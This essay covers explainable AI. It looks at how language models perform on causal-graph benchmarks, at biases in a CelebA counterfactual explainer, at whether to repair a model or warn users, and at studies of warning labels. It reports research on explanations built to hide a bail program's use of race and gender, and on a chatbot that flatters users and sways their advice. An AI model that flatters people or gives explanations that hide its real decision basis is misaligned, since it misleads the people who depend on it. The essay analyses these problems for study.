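A language model set the direction of most of the CelebA arrows. Researchers usually test language models on this task by giving them a subject that already has a causal graph and counting the arrows that are missing, added or reversed. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) includes one test that gave a model only the variables' names and another that gave it only their descriptions.

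| Standard test graph | Arrows in the graph | Errors, names only | Errors, descriptions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cancer | 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Child | 25 | 27.3 | 31.3 |
| Insurance | 52 | 41.3 | 44.3 |
| Alarm | 46 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Hailfinder | 66 | 118.7 | 119.8 |

Drawing no arrows would have produced as many errors as there are arrows in the graph. The model made more errors than that on Child and Hailfinder, and only slightly fewer on Alarm. The tests deliberately withheld information and were harder than the task in the CelebA experiment, where the data had already shown which concepts were linked. The scores also don't measure direction separately, so a model could get these scores and still be good at choosing which way an arrow points.

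The perfect score on Asia, a small textbook network about lung disease, may come from memory. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) asked gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to list the arrows in five published networks. The model reproduced Asia almost perfectly, leaving out only a variable that combines two of the diseases. For the other four networks, including Alarm, the paper found little or no sign of memorisation.

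Other recent tests disagree about how much memory contributes. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) compared its own method with one that relies on a language model and a list of correlations. The gap was smaller on Child, which the language model had probably seen in training, than on a dataset the researchers had assembled themselves. They take this as a sign that the rival method benefited from memory. Their own method gave similar results with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and with three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and GPT-4.1 nano.

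*DMCD* (2026), however, reports no evidence of memorised graphs, and its language model didn't appear to have learned about the papers the test graphs came from. The researchers conclude that the model relied on the meaning of the variables' names and descriptions. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) calls for new tests, which would help settle whether models rely on memorised graphs. Larger models might do better than the small ones in these studies.

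A model that has never seen a particular graph can still draw on published knowledge. Its training text may include thousands of statements that smoking causes lung cancer, and using them is fine, since human experts learn from books too. This becomes a problem on subjects where the books are unreliable or disagree. Test graphs provide little evidence about how a model does on these subjects, because scoring a test requires an agreed answer. Human experts also drew most of the graphs in the table, so an answer scored as an error may sometimes be a reasonable alternative to the expert's.

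If a correlation in the CelebA data came from how the photographs were chosen, either causal direction the language model could give would be wrong.

A language model may also share the biases of the data, because it learns from text produced by much the same society as the photographs. If magazines print more pictures of smiling women and also describe women as naturally cheerful, the photographs will contain the correlation and the language model will have learned an explanation for it. Explainees who read the same magazines, and many human experts, will probably find the resulting causal arrow obvious. Their agreement with the model would then be weak evidence that the arrow is right.

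## When to change a model and when to warn the explainee

If the expert and the explainee share a mistaken belief about causes, and the data reflect it too, nobody may notice. Sometimes, however, the makers of an explanation discover that one of their assumptions is distorting it. Bjøru and colleagues say the makers must then adapt the model or, if that isn't feasible, inform the explainee about "the biased context in which the explanations are valid".

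"The model" here is the explanation model. The rule follows a discussion of the assumptions behind the concept vocabulary, the causal model and the image generator, any of which can bias an explanation even when nothing is wrong with the classifier. Good reasons to change a classifier concern its decisions. If the generator adds a tie whenever it makes a face older, changing the classifier won't help, because the generator will still add ties and the explanation will misdescribe the new classifier too.

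The rule puts repair before warning, which seems right, since a repair also protects people who never read warnings. But it applies only once somebody has found a bias, and the researchers checked their generator mainly by looking at its pictures. They also don't say when a repair stops being feasible. Training a generator on exact ages, for example, would require new labels, which are expensive but possible to get. If a company can call a repair "not feasible" because it is inconvenient, it could always choose to warn people instead.

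The makers could also decline to answer. If a bias could reverse the answer to a question and nobody can correct the bias, an explanation with a warning may be worse than no explanation.

### Five biases in the CelebA system

Bjøru and colleagues discuss all five weak points below and suggest several of the repairs. The signs and the wording of the warnings are illustrations.

| Source of bias | Sign | Repair | Warning if nobody can repair it |
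|---|---|---|---|
| The vocabulary lacks a concept, such as ties | Faces gain ties when the generator makes them older | Add ties to the vocabulary and retrain the generator | "Some of the influence we credit to age may come from ties." |
| An arrow reflects how someone chose the photographs | Gender and smiling are unrelated in photographs chosen another way | Remove the arrow, or include the selection in the causal model | "If we change a person's gender, our answer may include a change in smiling that wouldn't happen." |
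| The generator shifts the age of borderline faces | The label changes when the generator redraws a face with every concept kept the same | Use exact ages or narrower age groups | "For people who are neither clearly young nor clearly old, we may blame glasses for a change in apparent age." |
| The classifier and the explanation model learned from the same photographs | Results change when the generator learns from other photographs | Use separate data, and ask an expert to check the correlations | "Both models may have learned the same fault, so finding no fault here doesn't rule one out." |
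| The data imply that about three-quarters of people never go grey | Grey hair is more common among old people elsewhere | Adjust the shares to match outside figures | "For people unlike those in our photographs, we probably understate how often ageing brings grey hair." |

Adding a missing concept helps because, during training, other classifiers check whether each picture from the generator shows the concepts on the list. If the list includes age but not ties, the generator can add ties to older faces without penalty. Adding ties to the list penalizes the generator whenever it confuses the two.

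The generator's effect on borderline faces is harder to fix. The framework requires the remainder, w, to be independent of the concepts, but the researchers used the whole original photograph as w, so w still contained the old concept values. They relied on the generator to overwrite those values and inspected samples to see whether it had.

Redrawing the faces with their glasses still on would show how much this matters. Suppose a classifier labels 100 people in their thirties "old", and removing their glasses changes 36 of the labels to "young". If redrawing the same 100 faces with their glasses on changes 30 of those 36 labels and no others, removing the glasses made a difference in only 6 cases. Starting from the redrawn faces wouldn't fix the other 30 explanations, because the classifier already labels those faces "young" and there is no "old" label left to explain, so those 30 people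 need at least a warning.

The figure for grey hair shows why reporting an interval isn't always enough. The full model's 0.121 for the young woman in the CelebA photograph was the probability that ageing would have given her grey hair, glasses or both. Her chance of going grey in that model is about 0.074. If hair and glasses respond to age independently, her chance of needing glasses must be about 0.05, because

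1 − (1 − 0.074) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.12

If half of all women like her would go grey, the probability would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.53. This is far above the reported interval of 0.121 to 0.138, which covers every choice of functions that fits the photographs but assumes the photographs are reliable.

Whether 0.121 is wrong depends on whom the classifier will judge. The figure could be right for celebrities, since they may dye their hair, and a sentence telling the explainee where the data came from would then be enough. If the classifier will judge the general public, its makers should adjust the figures, which takes little more than a reliable survey of grey hair.

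### When a simplification becomes deceptive

The biases in the table can all arise by accident, but someone could also introduce them on purpose. Sullivan's *SIDEs*, the source of the Dutch nitrogen example, examines when a distortion stops being a useful idealisation and becomes deceptive. Idealisations are also false, so falsehood alone can't be the test. The nitrogen model's shortcut was a problem because it biased the answer to the question people were using the model to settle. It is reasonable to call a simplification deceptive when its makers use it even though they know, or could easily find out, that it will lead people to a false conclusion that matters to them.

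*Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) proposes a standard that is easier to measure. It compares an explanation with the output of a reference method that the explainee trusts, such as LIME or SHAP, and treats differences between them as a sign of deception. This would catch someone who had tampered with the scores. But the paper acknowledges that the reference method may be imperfect, and an explanation that repeated its errors would pass.

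Agreement with the classifier's decisions isn't a safe standard either, as Lakkaraju and Bastani showed with a program for bail decisions. They first asked 47 law students which features such a program should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted it to consider previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a program that used race and gender and ignored the other two. It was a readable set of if-then rules. Forty-one of the students each saw either the rules themselves or one of three explanations of them, and said whether they would trust the program enough to deploy it.

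| What the students saw | Agreement with the program's decisions | Students who trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| The program's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and criminal history | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with criminal history only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are very large. The misleading explanations could match the program so closely because other features carried much of the same information as race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the match can even be perfect. If two features always have the same value and a program uses one of them, an explanation that mentions only the other will predict every decision correctly. An auditor could expose such an explanation by changing one feature at a time and running the program, but not by counting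 how often the explanation and the program agree.

An explanation can also mislead people when nobody intended it to. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines programs that classify a text in two steps. The first step highlights some of the words, and the second classifies the text using only those words. Researchers have usually accepted the highlights as faithful because the second step has no other input. Readers naturally assume that the meaning of the highlighted words decided the classification.

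That assumption may be false. During training, the first step might learn to highlight words near the beginning of a text for one verdict and near the end for the other, and the second step could then ignore what the words mean. Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether this was possible by training another program to predict the verdicts from the positions of the highlights alone. On film reviews, it was right 69 per cent of the time for one system and 54 per cent for another, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They point out that this shows only that the systems could have used the positions, not that they did.

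In another of their examples, a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but disappointingly short. The first step could in effect base its verdict on the word "Iran" and then highlight only "disappointed". The second step would reach the same verdict, and the reader would see a sensible reason unrelated to how the first step reached its verdict.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an explanation has to describe the program's causal process and fit what people will assume about that process. They suggest reversing the order, so that the program first reaches a verdict from the whole text, then selects words as evidence for it, and finally checks that those words alone would lead to the same verdict. Under the rule from Bjøru and colleagues, this is a repair rather than a warning. It supports a more modest claim that readers are less likely to misunderstand, and it doesn't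 make the original program less accurate.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) goes further and challenges the idea that an explanation is good to the extent that it reflects what happens inside the model. It recommends also considering what people take an explanation to mean and whether they can use it. It warns that faithful but unusable explanations fail as predictably as friendly ones with little connection to the model. The bail experiment shows why usefulness can't be the only standard. The students could easily understand and use the last explanation in the table, and it led most of them to trust a program they would otherwise have rejected.

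### When the classifier should change

The makers of a classifier should change it if a sound explanation shows that it depends on something it shouldn't. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as lower risk is a clear case, because a hospital that relied on it might send those patients home. Whether a dependence is acceptable often varies with how the classifier is used. Judging age by grey hair does little harm in a program that sorts holiday photographs, but it could be unfair in one that checks whether job applicants are near retirement.

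Developers should confirm the dependence before they act on it. For the grey-hair result, photographs of real people before and after dyeing their hair would be a better test than the generator's poor pictures.

Deleting a feature such as race or gender from a model may not remove its bias. Suppose the owners of the bail program had replaced it with the explanation that mentioned only criminal history. The new program would not have referred to race or gender, but it would have made the same decision as the old one in about 98 per cent of cases. Anyone who changes a classifier to remove a bias therefore has to compare its decisions for different groups before and after the change.

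Another reason to change a classifier is that it makes important decisions that nobody can explain faithfully. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining such classifiers after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause great harm. She recommends models that people can read directly and gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) similarly argues that high-stakes decisions probably never require an opaque model. It says that the field developed around low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, and that most people don't even try to build an interpretable model.

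The bail experiment gives this position some support. Almost every student who saw the program's actual rules rejected it, which is possible only when people can read a program's rules. But the experiment also shows a limit of readable rules. If the criminal-history explanation had been the real program, the students would have read a completely faithful account of it, and most would probably have approved it, even though it treated defendants almost exactly as the rejected program did.

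Lakkaraju and Bastani give the usual reply to Rudin, that complex models are typically more accurate. Whether a complex model is more accurate has to be settled case by case. Short rules have succeeded at predicting strokes, for example, but we can infer little from that about photographs of faces.

Others reply that we can trust an opaque model without explaining it. Knoks and Raleigh describe a proposal by Durán and Jongsma to rely on a medical program if it comes from a reliable process, where reliability is judged by tests of the program, its record in use and expert knowledge. Babic and colleagues argue that healthcare regulators should demand reliable performance instead of explanations. Knoks and Raleigh agree that a good record is sometimes enough, particularly when future cases will resemble past ones, as with standardised scans of a single organ, but they are less confident when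 the inputs vary more.

A patient who wants an accurate diagnosis has good reason to accept an opaque model if it is reliable. Reliability is less help to a refused loan applicant, who may want to contest the decision or find out how to reverse it. The model may also make many mistakes about people like her even if its average record is excellent. For decisions like this, the owner of an opaque model should at least try to build a readable one. If the readable model is as accurate and as fair, there is little reason to keep the opaque one.

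Both conditions matter, because a classifier that is easier to explain can be worse for some of the people it judges. Suppose a lender assesses 900 employees and 100 self-employed people, and its classifier makes the wrong decision about 10 per cent of each group, or 100 people in all. The lender replaces it with a two-line rule about monthly salary that everyone can understand. The rule is wrong about 60 employees and 35 self-employed people. Total mistakes fall from 100 to 95, so the change looks like an improvement if the lender checks only overall accuracy, but the error rate for the self-employed has risen from 10 to 35 per cent.

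### Whether warnings work

We can't count on people to notice an unfaithful explanation by themselves. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), a study of 327 people, an unfaithful explanation reduced trust in a moderately accurate system, while a faithful one didn't. But with a highly accurate system, both kinds reduced trust, so a drop in trust doesn't show that an explanation is unfaithful.

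Lakkaraju and Bastani told all the students in their study beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Most of those who saw the misleading explanations still trusted the program. Since everyone got the warning, we can't tell whether it had any effect. It was also the wrong warning, because the students needed to know that the program used race and gender. Six other students could explore several explanations and ask how the program treated different groups, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that letting people ask questions may help more than a general warning.

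Tešić and Hahn tested a note that more directly addressed the mistake people were making. Their 271 participants advised a friend who wanted a higher salary. Some saw explanations such as that an AI system would have predicted a higher salary if he had owned an office plant. The note said that the system had learned correlations and that its explanations described those correlations, not what actually causes higher salaries. Participants saw the note on its own page and again before the questions.

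People who saw the explanations with the note were significantly less willing to recommend things like buying a plant than people who saw the explanations without it (p = 0.01), and no more willing than people who saw only the predictions. This is the most encouraging result for warnings, but recommendations fell for almost all the features, so a general note may weaken some justified beliefs, such as that a degree can raise a person's salary, along with the unjustified ones.

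More recent results are weaker. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to judge 15 predictions each from a program that looks for skin cancer. Each prediction came with a reliability score and a map of the important pixels. One group first learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change both the prediction and the explanation, and saw one confident and one unconfident prediction as examples.

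The researchers compared people's trust in each prediction, and their estimates of its accuracy, with six measures of how well the program had performed. The warned group differed significantly from a group given no examples on three of the six measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. The warned group didn't differ from a group that saw the same kinds of example without the warning, so we can't attribute the effect to the warning alone. People's judgements also didn't match the program's performance any better as they worked through the cases.

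Ventura and colleagues conclude that the predictions people saw mattered more than anything they had learned beforehand. The set of predictions explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how well trust matched performance, and the information given beforehand explained about another 3 per cent. However, part of the 31 per cent comes from the method. The sets differed in accuracy, so a person who gave every prediction the same rating would look well calibrated with one set and badly calibrated with another. In the raw trust ratings, the two figures were much closer, at 6.4 and 5.4 per cent.

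A warning may also change what people think of a system without changing what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that tended to flatter them about a real conflict. A label saying only that they were talking to an AI did not measurably change their opinion of it. Labels that mentioned the flattery made the chatbot seem less objective, and one that also described the flattery's possible effects slightly lowered ratings of its answers. But the labels barely changed how much its advice influenced people. The study was about advice, not explanations, but a refused applicant might similarly doubt an explanation and still follow it.

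*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier research found only some ways of communicating uncertainty helpful. The form of an explanation may also matter. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people relied on an AI more when they received counterfactual explanations with intervals than when they received no explanation, while counterfactual explanations with single values had no significant effect. The advantage of intervals disappeared when important information about the case was hidden. But more reliance is an improvement only when the AI is right, so this result doesn't show that intervals protect people from mistakes.

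People who know a little about the subject may need a warning most. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants said whether they could solve each problem themselves. Those who already knew the answer could check the AI's answer without help. Those who thought they might solve it with more time seemed most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short summary of the AI's reasoning. Those who couldn't solve it did better with explanations than with the answer alone.

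### What a usable warning says

"This explanation is an approximation" is true of nearly every explanation, so it gives people no reason to treat one conclusion differently from another. A usable warning says which conclusion may be wrong, for whom, and in which direction. The thirty-five-year-old man whose glasses seemed to make a classifier label him "old" could read:

"When we removed your glasses, the label changed to 'young'. But our software also made your skin look smoother. For people in their thirties, this test tends to exaggerate the effect of glasses, so it doesn't show that yours caused the label."

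If the makers can calculate the answer under each assumption, they should give each answer. For the smiling woman, they could give 1/3 and 0, and say which assumption about gender and smiling leads to each. If they don't know the direction of the error, they should say so. They should also say which conclusions are still reliable, since a general warning may lead people to discard those too.

The warning should appear beside the conclusion it qualifies, because a person may skip the introduction and read only the explanation of her own case. None of the experiments above tested this kind of warning. The labels on the flattering chatbot, for instance, described a fault in the whole system, not in a particular piece of advice. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a small study that found general AI disclaimers ineffective, recommends comparing them with warnings about specific claims. The study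 is weak evidence against disclaimers, because its 52 participants rated their own trust and the researchers didn't check whether they had read the disclaimers, but the comparison it recommends would be a sensible next experiment.

European law also limits when a warning is enough. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that people in this position can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be. An explanation of some other procedure would probably not meet this standard, even with a disclaimer. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides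 for a separate right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part an AI system played in certain high-risk decisions.
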